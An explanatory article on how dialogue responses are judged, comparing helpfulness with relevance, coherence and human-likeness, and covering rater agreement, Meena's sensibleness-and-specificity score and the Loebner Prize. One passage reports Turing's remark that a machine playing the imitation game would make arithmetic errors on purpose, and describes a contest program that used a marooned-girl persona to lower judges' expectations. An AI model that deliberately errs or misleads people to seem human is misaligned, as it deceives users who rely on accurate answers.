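# Helpfulness as a measure of dialogue response quality, compared with relevance, coherence and human-likeness

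## How a dialogue response is judged

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people. ELIZA, one of the earliest, dates from 1966 and imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. Siri and ChatGPT are later examples. *Conversation and its Structure* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a dialogue as a sequence of turns. Each turn is one speaker's contribution and may be a single word or several sentences. The context is the conversation so far, and a response is the next turn.

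Two versions of a dialogue system will usually reply differently to the same context, so its developers need a criterion for deciding which reply is better. One criterion is helpfulness, a person's judgement that a response helps the user with what they are trying to do. Researchers also use relevance (whether the response is on topic), coherence (whether it follows sensibly from the conversation and does not contradict it) and human-likeness (how much it reads like something a person would say). A response can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the choice of criterion can decide which system is judged better.

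### Why one context has many good responses

Good responses to the same context can share almost no words, or even much meaning. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) show this in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* with the example of a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency operator. The operator might ask when it happened, whether the burglar took anything, whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or might simply promise to send someone. Good responses vary this much partly because a turn is an action as well as a string of words, and a context often leaves room for several actions, such as asking, promising or advising.

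Gupta and colleagues also tested how common this is. They took 1,000 written conversations, cut them at every turn to make 6,740 contexts, and paid crowd workers to write four more replies to each. Other workers then rated a sample of replies from 100 of these contexts. They judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original replies.

Some contexts allow fewer good replies than others. "What are you doing tonight?", an example from *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), has many good answers, while a question about a bus timetable may have only one. In *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems*, Moghe, Arora and colleagues (2018) asked workers for three suitable replies to each test item, and 78% of the items ended up with more than one. For some of the others, such as those that called for a fact, the workers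 could find only one.

This variety in acceptable responses makes it hard to mark a response against an answer key. It also causes problems for many automatic metrics, which are scores a program computes without asking a person to judge the response, so researchers rely on human raters.

### Open conversation and conversation with a task

Dialogue research developed along two lines. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) distinguishes task-oriented systems, which help a user complete a specific task such as finding a restaurant, from chatbots, which imitate the looser talk people have with one another. Task-oriented systems are easier to score because a researcher can measure the task success rate, such as the percentage of times the system booked the right flight or put the right event in the calendar.

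Counting wrong details gives a finer score than checking whether the task succeeded. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in a certain room. The system records the right person and room but puts the time at 11:30. One of the three details is wrong, so the error rate is one third. The system fails on task success because the right event is not in the calendar, and the user would probably judge it the same way.

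Open conversation has no specific goal, such as booking a table, so there is no success rate to compute. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, give this as the reason human raters are needed. They surveyed 105 papers in which people had rated chatbots and found more than 27 criteria in use, with few papers using the same set.

The division between chat systems and task-oriented systems is less clear than it was, because modern systems do both. A user can complain about the railway and ask for a route home in the same message.

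### Four criteria and a cancelled train

Stripped of the differences in phrasing between studies, the four criteria come down to these questions.

| Criterion | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Does this read like something a person would say? |
| Relevance | Is this on the topic of the user's turn or request? |
| Coherence | Does this follow sensibly from the conversation, without contradicting it? |
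| Helpfulness | Does this help the user with what they are trying to do? |

Published definitions overlap more than the table suggests, and researchers disagree about where relevance stops and coherence begins.

An invented example shows how a reply can meet some of the criteria but not others. A railway cancels the last train of the night. A traveller at the station tells a dialogue system about it and asks how to get home. The N12 night bus leaves from outside the station at 00:40 and goes to the traveller's town. Here are four possible replies.

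| Reply | Human-likeness | Relevance | Coherence | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Oh no, that's awful. I'd be furious." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: "Your last train has been cancelled." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: "The N12 night bus will get you home. It leaves from outside the station at 00:40." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: "The N12 night bus will get you home. It leaves from outside the station at 01:10." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the rater checks the time |

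Raters could dispute some of these marks. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a question sets up an expectation of an answer, and neither A nor B supplies one, so a strict rater could fail both on coherence. A more generous rater could call A helpful, arguing that a stranded person wants some sympathy, though the traveller asked for a way home.

Reply D is the hardest to judge. It differs from C in one detail, and a rater without a timetable has no reason to prefer either. But a traveller who trusts D will arrive half an hour after the bus has gone, while one who trusts C will get home. Helpfulness is a judgement, so it can be mistaken. Measured usefulness is a separate quantity, the difference a response makes to the user's results, such as accuracy or time, whatever anyone thinks of it. C and D may get the same helpfulness rating even though their measured usefulness differs greatly.

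### Choices behind a human rating

"Human raters preferred system X" can describe several different procedures. For example, some studies collect a rating for each response, while others collect a single rating for the whole conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that rating every turn draws attention to small differences, while rating the whole conversation catches faults that build up, such as repetition. If the system gave Reply A and then named the correct bus one turn later, a rater of single responses would mark A as unhelpful, but a rater of the whole conversation might have no complaint. Psychologists have found that people give extra weight to what comes first and last, so a bad stretch in the middle may lower a whole-conversation rating only slightly.

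A second choice is where the context comes from. In static evaluation, every system responds to the same fixed set of contexts, often taken from conversations between people, and raters judge the responses. In interactive evaluation, people converse with the system live. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers and found that 16 used static evaluation and two used interactive, largely because static evaluation costs less. But a static test usually covers one response per context, so it cannot show whether the system forgets what the user told it or recovers after a misunderstanding. If the traveller answers Reply C by saying that the bus does not run on Sundays, only a live conversation will show what the system does next.

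Ratings also differ in who gives them. A first-person rating comes from the user who had the conversation, and a third-party rating comes from someone who reads it afterwards. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) treat helpfulness as a first-person rating in their studies of question answering, crosswords and metaphor writing. They score accuracy in the first two tasks from a third-party perspective. The choice of rater is partly independent of the choice between static and interactive evaluation. For example, in the ACUTE-EVAL method of Li and colleagues, one set of people converses with the systems and a different set compares the transcripts. Some researchers now try to avoid asking the user for a new rating. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes an evaluator that uses a person's past ratings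 and conversations to estimate how that person would score a single turn.

Raters also need a form in which to answer, and there are three in common use:

- **Yes or no.** Sensibleness and specificity are ratings of this kind: whether a response makes sense in context, and whether it belongs to this context rather than to dozens of others.
- **A scale.** Finch and Choi found papers that rated the same quality, fluency, from 0 to 2, from 0 to 3, from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. Even on one scale, a strict rater's 3 may be a lenient rater's 4.
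- **A preference.** The rater picks the better of two responses. Strictness then matters much less, and developers can use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts the response people would choose. But a preference carries no information about whether either response was any good. Between A and B one must win, and neither gets the traveller home.

Smith and colleagues compared five combinations of these choices on the same pairs of chatbots. In their live conversations, a crowd worker and a bot each took six turns. Choosing between two responses at every turn worked well when the bots clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the context. Choosing between whole conversations worked better for differences that emerged slowly, such as the typical length of a reply. Rating one bot at a time worked best for bots that differed mainly in size. No method was best for every pair,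 so a study's failure to find a difference may be due to its method as much as its systems.

The wording of the question also affects how often raters agree. Li and colleagues showed raters one pair of conversations, one with a human speaker and one with a weak chatbot, and varied the question. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of answers agreed. When they told raters to suppose one speaker was interesting and one boring, and to name the more interesting, 86.7% agreed. Each question got only about 20 answers, all about the same pair of conversations, so the gap amounts to three or four people. The direction of the effect is believable, but the estimate of its size is unreliable. Li and colleagues also caution that raters can agree with each other and still have understood the question differently from the researcher.

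### Agreement between raters

Raters can disagree about whether the same reply is helpful, and their ratings may then reflect the raters more than the reply. Researchers therefore have several people rate the same items and report how far they agree. The percentage of matching ratings is misleading on its own, because raters who answer at random also agree some of the time. If nearly every reply is bad, two raters who nearly always say "no" will agree on most replies, even without reading them.

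Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that the raters show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small case that carries over easily to dialogue. Let two raters, Meg and Owen, each say whether ten replies are helpful. They give the same answer on six replies and different answers on four, so the observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. Between them they have given 20 answers, 14 of them "no" and 6 "yes". Now draw two answers at random from those 20. The probability that they differ is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), which is about 0.442. So

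α = 1 − (0.40 ÷ 0.442) ≈ 0.095

Meg and Owen agreed 60 per cent of the time, but an alpha of 0.095 means that their agreement was barely better than chance.

When ratings are on a scale, alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are, so that a 1 and a 5 count as a worse disagreement than a 4 and a 5. The researcher has to choose how to measure that distance, which affects the result. In Krippendorff's larger example, with four raters, alpha is 0.743 if all mismatches count equally and 0.849 if larger gaps count more.

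Real dialogue ratings often show the same drop from percentage to coefficient. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of onlookers judged which of two systems would satisfy the user more. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time, but kappa, a related coefficient that also corrects for chance, was only 0.304.

Agreement also varies by criterion. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowd workers read 200 conversations about which film to watch and rate them on 18 qualities from the point of view of the person who wanted a film. Alpha was 0.27 for helpfulness, which they call perceived usefulness, and 0.14 for human-likeness. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.67 to support even tentative conclusions, though Müller and colleagues do not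 apply this rule strictly, since people may honestly perceive a conversation differently. Averaging over about five raters made the scores more reliable. On a separate measure of reliability, which also has a maximum of 1 and allows for some raters being stricter than others, helpfulness rose from 0.28 for one rater to 0.67 for the average, and human-likeness from 0.12 to 0.41.

The comparison is a little unfair to human-likeness. Both speakers in these conversations were people, so their responses probably differed little in human-likeness, and alpha tends to be low when the items are nearly alike. High agreement also doesn't make a rating correct. Ten raters who trust the bus time in Reply D without checking it will all call the reply helpful, even if the time is wrong.

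## The view that a good response is one a person might have given

One way to judge a response is to ask whether a person might have given it. Some researchers call this quality "humanness" and others "naturalness". In their survey, Liang and Li take both terms to mean how plausible it is that a human produced the response. They prefer "naturalness" because "humanness" sounds like a property of the chatbot rather than of the response.

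### The case for a human standard

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) argue in *Spot The Bot* that developers should evaluate chatbots on how well they mimic people, because they train them on conversations between people. That is not quite enough, since a system's training data does not determine its purpose. A better argument is that open conversation often has no task to check a reply against, but a rater has taken part in thousands of conversations and knows what people say in them.

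Asking whether a person might have given a response also lets raters catch faults that nobody thought to list. A reply may be ungrammatical, contradict an earlier turn, ignore what the user asked or repeat itself, and any of these can make it look machine-made. "Your last train has been cancelled", as a reply to a traveller who has just reported the cancellation, is grammatical, true and on topic, yet few people would say it. A rater judging human-likeness only has to find the reply odd, whereas a developer's checklist would need an item for that particular fault.

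Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, turned this intuition into a definition. Suppose a judge sees responses one at a time, half of them from people and half from a model, and has to say where each came from. Their ideal measure is

L* = 2 × (the lowest error rate that any judge could achieve)

L* is 1 if the model responds exactly as people do, because even the best judge can then only guess and will be wrong half the time. It is 0 if the best judge can always tell the model's responses from people's. This judge would pick whichever was more likely to give this response in this context, a person or the model. The score falls if the model produces gibberish, which people don't, or if its repertoire is narrow, because people then give many replies that the model never would.

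Human raters fall short of this ideal judge because they don't know what the model never says. A chatbot that always answered "What are you doing tonight?" with "Going to the cinema" would fool a rater who saw the reply once. Hashimoto and colleagues measured the problem on a chatbot they had trained on Reddit comments. Twenty crowd workers rated how typical each response was, and the researchers estimated the score twice, from those ratings alone and from the ratings combined with the model's probabilities. When they set the model to favour its most likely words, the score from human ratings rose from 0.56 to 0.92, which is close to indistinguishable from people, but the combined score fell from 0.56 to 0.49. The replies had become more typical, but the model now covered less of the range of things people say.

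### The imitation game and the Loebner Prize

The idea of judging a response by whether a person might have given it goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In later versions, a judge usually tries to tell a program from a person.

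Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?" rather than to grade replies. But the game assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a person would naturally give, and later evaluators of chatbots adopted that assumption. Turing also thought the game's question-and-answer format could cover almost any field of human activity.

Turing's sample answers show that a reply can seem human without helping the person who asked. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the respondent declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, when the correct sum is 105,721. Turing later adds that a machine built to play the imitation game would get sums wrong on purpose, because accuracy would give it away.

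A defender of the human standard can reply that the comparison could be with an expert. Hashimoto and colleagues allow the reference responses to come from experts, and a bookkeeper would have got the sum right. This improves the standard but makes it much less simple to apply. Anyone can judge whether a person might have given a reply, but judging whether a good bookkeeper might have given it requires knowledge of bookkeeping.

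The first well-known attempt to stage the game as a contest was the Loebner Prize, held in Boston in November 1991. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the event from a referee's position. Ten judges each spent about seven minutes typing to each of eight respondents, six programs and two people. Every respondent had a single topic, and the rules required judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The judges then ranked the respondents from least to most human-like and drew a line where they thought the programs stopped and the people began. The ranking turned Turing's pass-or-fail test into a graded measure, which developers need to compare two systems.

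The two people ranked highest on average. The best program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges rated it as human. Shieber thought it won because of its topic. A nonsensical reply from a program that is supposed to be whimsical counts as whimsy, so no reply can count against it. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was there to discuss Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

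Some of this was due to the rules, since judges barred from trickery could not test a program very hard. The organisers later dropped the limit on topics, and *Human-Computer Conversation* describes the next winners. The 1997 program's replies included strong opinions about a White House visit the night before, and the 1998 program's character was a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Discussing recent news is a fair way to make a program seem human, and many users would welcome it, whereas the island story works by giving judges a reason to expect less of the program.

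### Asking raters directly

Researchers can test whether chatbots seem human without having people converse with them. In Deriu and colleagues' method, chatbots converse with each other. Crowd workers read the first few exchanges, mixed in with conversations between people, and label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. The researchers expected raters to identify every bot eventually, so they also measured how many exchanges this took. Each judgement took about 25 seconds, compared with two to four minutes for a person to converse with a bot. At that rate, a team could compare five chatbots using less than three hours of raters' time.

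Their method also uses disagreement between raters. A chatbot that convinces one of two raters that it is human has done better than one that convinces neither, so a split verdict is evidence about the chatbot as well as the raters.

Researchers still ask direct questions of this sort. *HAL* (2026) presents a way of training models to be more human-like. To test it, participants talked to two chatbots side by side and chose the one that seemed more human. Both chatbots were told to play the same character. Across 326 comparisons, the training made models seem more human, even against a strong commercial model.

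### Google's Meena study

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google, gives the fullest statement of the human standard. It describes Meena, a neural network chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Meena is now a historical system, but the evaluation the researchers designed for it is of more lasting interest.

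They split human-likeness into two yes/no questions, sensibleness first and then specificity. A response is not sensible if anything about it seems confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. Suppose someone says they love tennis. "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer can be both. A response that fails the first question automatically fails the second. The final score is the sensibleness and specificity average:

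SSA = (percentage of responses rated sensible + percentage rated specific) ÷ 2

Adiwardana and colleagues assembled 1,477 contexts of one to three turns for the static evaluation, partly from Loebner Prize transcripts. Five crowd workers labelled each response, agreeing on 76% of sensibleness labels and 66% of specificity labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 and 0.30). The researchers considered this reasonable for subjective questions, though both alphas are well below the usual threshold of 0.67. A chatbot's overall score is much steadier than any one label because it averages thousands of them. Across seven runs of the static evaluation on one version of Meena, with new responses each time, the standard deviation of the score was only 2 percentage points.

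In the interactive evaluation, crowd workers chatted with the system about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labelled each of its responses. Each version of the model was tested in 100 such conversations. Unlike Turing's interrogator, the workers knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the system had nothing to gain from making a typing error or telling a story about a desert island. This avoided the worst fault of the Loebner contests.

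### GenericBot and the need for a second question

Sensibleness alone is easy to satisfy. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters judged 70% of its responses sensible. DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, scored 62% on the same contexts, although it was the more human-like of the two.

| Static evaluation | Sensible | Specific | Average |
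|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |

DialoGPT gave riskier responses and so made more mistakes. It gets credit on the specificity question for the risky responses that worked, and the average ranks the two systems correctly.

The second question only partly fixes the problem, because a chatbot whose every reply was sensible but bland would still score 50%, about level with DialoGPT. It also makes the score a poorer measure of human-likeness in the strict sense, because people are often bland. In conversations between people, raters judged 97% of turns sensible but only 75% specific, for an average of 86%. A chatbot could score above 86% by being more specific than people are, and a higher score would then no longer mean a closer resemblance to them.

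### Meena's scores

The full version of Meena scored 79% in the interactive evaluation, seven points below the human score. A basic version scored 72%. Choosing each word from the 40 most likely instead of the whole vocabulary raised this to 74%, and filtering out repetitions raised it to 79%. The older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot scored 56% each, DialoGPT 48% and XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, 31%. Across versions of Meena, the score also rose as perplexity fell.

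The gap between Meena and people is inexact because their conversations were collected and labelled differently. Volunteers inside Google held the human conversations, and five independent workers voted on each turn, whereas in the standard procedure for chatbots, the worker who held the conversation also labelled it. XiaoIce was at a greater disadvantage because most of its volunteers shared one account and had no clear way to reset the system between conversations, which its developers said would harm its replies. The volunteers still reported that XiaoIce showed empathy and personality. Many people would call those human qualities, but neither labelling question covers them.

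### How much the correlation shows

To test whether their two questions captured human-likeness, Adiwardana and colleagues reran the static evaluation and asked workers directly whether each response looked like one a human might give. They plotted each chatbot's score on that question against its sensibleness and specificity average. A straight line fitted to the points had an R² of 0.96, meaning that one score accounted for 96% of the variation in the other.

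Sensibleness alone gave an R² of 0.99 and specificity alone 0.89, so adding specificity to the average made the match slightly worse. Deriu and colleagues later found, similarly, that sensibleness generally affected how soon raters spotted a bot, while specificity mostly made no difference. They could not tell whether specificity was irrelevant to that kind of conversation or whether their bots were not vague enough for raters to notice. Either way, the best reason for including specificity is that it stops systems like GenericBot from scoring well.

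An R² of 0.96 is less impressive when the systems are few and far apart. The plot had one point for each chatbot with a static score, which excludes Mitsuku and XiaoIce, and its top point was people. Almost any sensible measure will place people above a weak chatbot. Here is an invented case with six chatbots:

| Chatbot | Sensibleness and specificity average | Responses rated human-like |
|---|---|---|
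| P | 40% | 40% |
| Q | 50% | 50% |
| R | 76% | 86% |
| S | 78% | 84% |
| T | 80% | 82% |
| U | 82% | 80% |

R² for these figures is also 0.96, but the correlation comes entirely from the two weak chatbots. The average ranks the four good chatbots in exactly the reverse order of human-likeness, so a developer who used it to choose between them would pick the least human-like.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows this happening with real data. It re-examined automatic metrics for machine translation, which researchers had validated by correlating them with human ratings across many systems. One metric had a correlation of 0.92 over 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 without two outliers. (These correlations run from −1 to 1; R² is their square.) In German–English, two metrics had a correlation of 1 with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1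 for those ranked first to fourth.

Mathur and colleagues do not conclude that metrics fail on good systems, because the correlation among so few systems of similar quality varies by chance. In some language pairs, it rose when they removed an outlier. The same caution applies to Meena. Its two questions may well rank good chatbots correctly, but the 0.96 correlation is poor evidence that they do. It supports the more modest claim that the questions can separate chatbots that talk nonsense from those that mostly don't. That was useful in 2020, when many chatbots still talked nonsense.

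The choice of contexts narrows the claim further. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts were mostly small talk about likes, hobbies and feelings, with no arithmetic and no factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. In one of the conversations they published, a user who feels ill asks Meena for suggestions, and Meena replies that it wishes it knew and is sorry it can't help. In another, Meena recommends two films and names two actors as their stars, but according to its own later replies, neither actor is in either film. A friend might well have given the first reply, or even the second if they were confused about the films.

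The developers of LaMDA, Google's next chatbot, kept both questions. *Appropriateness is all you need!* (Kempt, Lavie and Nagel, 2023) reports that the developers added ratings for whether a response was interesting, whether it was safe and whether external sources supported it. They also rated helpfulness for versions of LaMDA with a particular role.

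## The view that a good response fits the conversation

Raters can judge whether a response fits its conversation without deciding whether a person would have said it. The main criteria are relevance and coherence, and researchers often add consistency (whether the system avoids contradicting itself) and informativeness (whether the response tells the user anything). A reply can do well on all four even if it is too stilted to pass for human.

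### The case for relevance and coherence

Most of the evidence for these judgements is in the transcript. A reader can see from the conversation that a reply about the weather would be off topic, or that a system that recommends a bus and then says there are none has contradicted itself, but would need a timetable to spot the wrong bus time in Reply D.

Relevance and coherence also apply to any conversation, since even in a chat about tennis the replies can wander off topic or contradict each other. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) draws on linguistics and cognitive science to argue that natural dialogue depends on coherence, consistency and common ground (what both speakers take as given), and that a score cannot capture these if it only compares a response's wording with a reference answer.

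Separate scores can also show developers what to fix. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) designed a method for this in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Students held 400 conversations, averaging 30 turns each, with four chatbots. Trained outside raters then marked whether each chatbot response showed any of 16 behaviours. About 10% of responses ignored the user, 10–20% brought in something irrelevant, and 15–20% went against common sense, but fewer than 1% were hard to understand. A developer who knew only that users rated a chatbot 3 out of 5 could not tell which of these faults to work on. However, applying the labels the researchers recommended took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight scales.

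Onlookers agree about fit less often than this case suggests. For *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), annotators trained in linguistics read 100 conversations in each of several languages and marked the chatbots' faults. Across the four languages with two annotators, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 for irrelevance and from 0.24 to 0.59 for incoherence, but from 0.74 to 0.84 for factual errors. The annotators were free to look facts up, which probably helped. Judging from the text alone is convenient, but drawing on outside evidence can be more reliable.

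### Definitions that overlap and shift

In their survey of 105 papers, Liang and Li sorted the criteria into seven groups according to what the definitions had in common.

| What the group covers | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Writing quality | Fluency, grammaticality, correctness, readability, understandability |
| Flow of the conversation | Relevance, coherence, consistency, sensibleness, listening, maintaining context, logic |
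| Detail | Informativeness, diversity, specificity, proactivity, flexibility |
| General opinion | Overall quality, appropriateness, naturalness, humanness, adequacy |
| The user's experience | Engagingness, interestingness |
| Emotion | Empathy, emotion |
| Others | Inquisitiveness, for example |

The second group contains seven names for closely related qualities, and researchers use the names inconsistently. About half of the papers that rated "coherence" were actually rating relevance, consistency or whether the chatbot kept to the context. Helpfulness is not among the 26 criteria in the first six groups, perhaps because the survey covered only chatbots without a task.

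Finch and Choi did a similar exercise on a smaller set of papers. They found 21 criteria, 11 of which appeared in only one paper, and reduced them to eight. But they drew the boundaries differently, treating coherence, logic, sensibleness and appropriateness as other names for relevance and keeping consistency separate. One paper in their survey defined coherence as relevance to the input, while another defined consistency as whether the reply was fluent and grammatical.

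More recent definitions of coherence and relevance still overlap. In *OPENLGAUGE*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) present a tool that uses language models to score text. For dialogue, they define coherence as how meaningfully a response continues the conversation, relevance as how closely it keeps to the topic, and appropriateness as how well its meaning and use suit the context. They acknowledge that relevance partly overlaps with coherence, and that appropriateness may largely overlap with both. The meaning of coherence also depends on the task. For a summary, for example, it describes how well the parts of the text fit together.

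Definitions of coherence can differ even within a paper. *SKG-Eval* (2026) includes two prompts for rating coherence with a language model. With one, the model judges whether the response is internally consistent and logically structured, and with the other, whether it follows from the user's turn and addresses what the user asked.

Some definitions of relevance also include part of helpfulness. A prompt in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) defines answers as relevant if they are "related or useful" to the conversation. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) require a relevant response to suit the previous turn and fulfil the user's interest.

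These differences can change whether a response is judged to be good. A traveller asked how to get home, and Reply B was "Your last train has been cancelled."

| Source | Criterion | Definition | Does Reply B meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch and Choi | Relevance | On topic, given the immediately preceding turns | Yes |
| Siro and colleagues | Relevance | Suits the previous turn and fulfils the user's interest | No |
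| *SKG-Eval*, first prompt | Coherence | Internally consistent and logically structured | Yes |
| *SKG-Eval*, second prompt | Coherence | Follows from the user's turn and addresses it | No |

Overlap between the criteria does little harm within a single study if the researchers state their definitions and apply them to every system, but it causes problems when someone compares studies. A system that scores 90% for relevance in one paper may be worse than a system that scores 70% in another, because the second was judged by a stricter definition of relevance.

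### Which criteria go with overall quality

If a response is good because it fits the conversation, conversations with relevant and coherent responses should get higher overall ratings. Finch and Choi tested this on 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university competition to build chatbots. Users had already rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers picked 20 at each rating. One of the researchers then rated the same conversations for overall quality and on seven criteria, also from 1 to 5. The results for relevance follow.

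| Overall rating | Average relevance when the expert gave this overall rating | Average relevance when the user gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 4.33 | 3.30 |

Relevance rises steadily with the expert's overall rating but only unevenly with the user's, perhaps partly because the expert rated both relevance and overall quality, and someone who dislikes a conversation may mark it down on everything. The expert and the users also agreed little about overall quality, with a kappa of 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 when the researchers reduced the scale to low and high. The expert gave only three conversations a 5, so the last figure in the expert's column is especially uncertain. Finch and Choi call the analysis preliminary.

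Their results for consistency are inconclusive for a different reason. The chatbot's developers had curated its responses by hand, and average consistency was close to 5 at every level of overall quality. Consistency may matter a great deal to users, but this can't be tested with conversations that are nearly all consistent.

The 2022 study by Finch and colleagues provides better evidence because the students who held the conversations rated their overall quality, while outside observers labelled the chatbots' behaviours. Irrelevance, ignoring the user, contradiction, repetition and signs of emotional understanding all helped predict the students' ratings. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors, but how well a chatbot used factual knowledge predicted the ratings poorly.

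Most of these behaviours also added information that the others lacked, which supports scoring them separately. Ratings of whole conversations added less distinct information, because scores on the eight scales largely duplicated each other. The study covered only four chatbots, and the students were chatting without a task. Factual knowledge would presumably matter more to users with a task, such as finding out when a bus leaves.

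Siro and colleagues studied 40 conversations that had a task: one person recommended films to another. They asked five crowd workers to read each conversation and rate the recommender as if it were a system. The workers rated three responses for relevance and interestingness, then rated the whole conversation on four more criteria and gave an overall impression from 1 to 5. One of the four criteria was "interest arousal", or whether the recommender tried to interest the user in an unfamiliar film. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in overall impression each set of ratings could account for.

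| Ratings used | Variation in overall impression accounted for |
|---|---|
| Interestingness | 26% |
| Relevance | 57% |
| Relevance and interestingness | 58% |
| Task completion | 69% |
| Interest arousal | 70% |
| All six criteria | 84% |

Relevance did much better than interestingness, and adding interestingness to it made almost no difference. But workers were sometimes satisfied with a conversation despite an irrelevant response. Of the responses they rated irrelevant, 43% came from conversations that satisfied them overall, compared with 96% of the relevant ones. One possible explanation, based on workers' comments, is that some forgave a run of poor suggestions if the recommender found a good film at the end.

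These averages also hide differences between workers. Siro and colleagues found that relevant responses mattered most to some workers, while for others an interesting response was enough. The researchers classed eight of the 40 conversations as subjective because workers disagreed so much about them. A formula that gives each criterion a fixed weight would therefore be inaccurate for many workers, even though it would describe the average one.

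The 57% figure for relevance partly reflects whether the recommender helped, because Siro and colleagues' definition of relevance includes fulfilling the user's interest. The same workers also rated both the separate criteria and the overall impression, so the problem that affected Finch and Choi's expert may have affected them too.

### Multiplying informativeness by relevance

Separate scores do not say which of two systems is better if each wins on a different criterion. Averaging the criteria gives an answer, but it lets a strength on one make up for a complete failure on another. Ko, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Dialogue Responses from a Semantic Latent Space*, multiplied instead. Their crowd workers rated each response from 0 to 3 for informativeness and from 0 to 3 for relevance. The researchers then calculated

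useful information score = average over all responses of (informativeness × relevance)

The reasoning is that information is worthless if it is off topic, and an on-topic reply is worth little if it contains no information. Here is an invented case with two systems and two responses from each:

| Response | Informativeness | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, first response | 3 | 0 | 0 |
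| System X, second response | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| System Y, first response | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| System Y, second response | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both systems average 1.5 for informativeness and 1.5 for relevance. But System X never gives relevant information, so it scores (0 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0, while System Y scores (2 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2. The multiplication has to come before the averaging, because averaging first would give both systems 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

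The same effect appears in Ko and colleagues' results. They tested each model on 500 prompts from a collection of small talk, and three workers rated each response. SpaceFusion, an earlier model, averaged 1.66 for informativeness and 1.05 for relevance, while their own model averaged 1.35 and 1.29. Multiplying these averages gives 1.74 for both models. The new model still scored higher for useful information, at 1.97 compared with 1.84, because its informative responses were more often the relevant ones.

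Multiplying the two ratings has its own weakness, because the result depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 3, a very informative but off-topic response scores 3 × 0 = 0, while a slightly informative and slightly relevant one scores 1 × 1 = 1. If the same four levels were numbered from 1 to 4, the two responses would tie, at 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 2 = 4. Ko and colleagues also designed the score for the study in which their own models scored highest on it. Despite its name, the score does not show whether the information was useful, because neither rating measures whether it is true.

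### Criteria that modern models usually meet

Relevance distinguishes dialogue systems well only if some of them often give irrelevant replies. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, argue that this is no longer so. In their example, a user asks what kind of service a speaker provides to clients online. The older chatbot Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?", which GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for relevance. Replies from two newer models both got 5.

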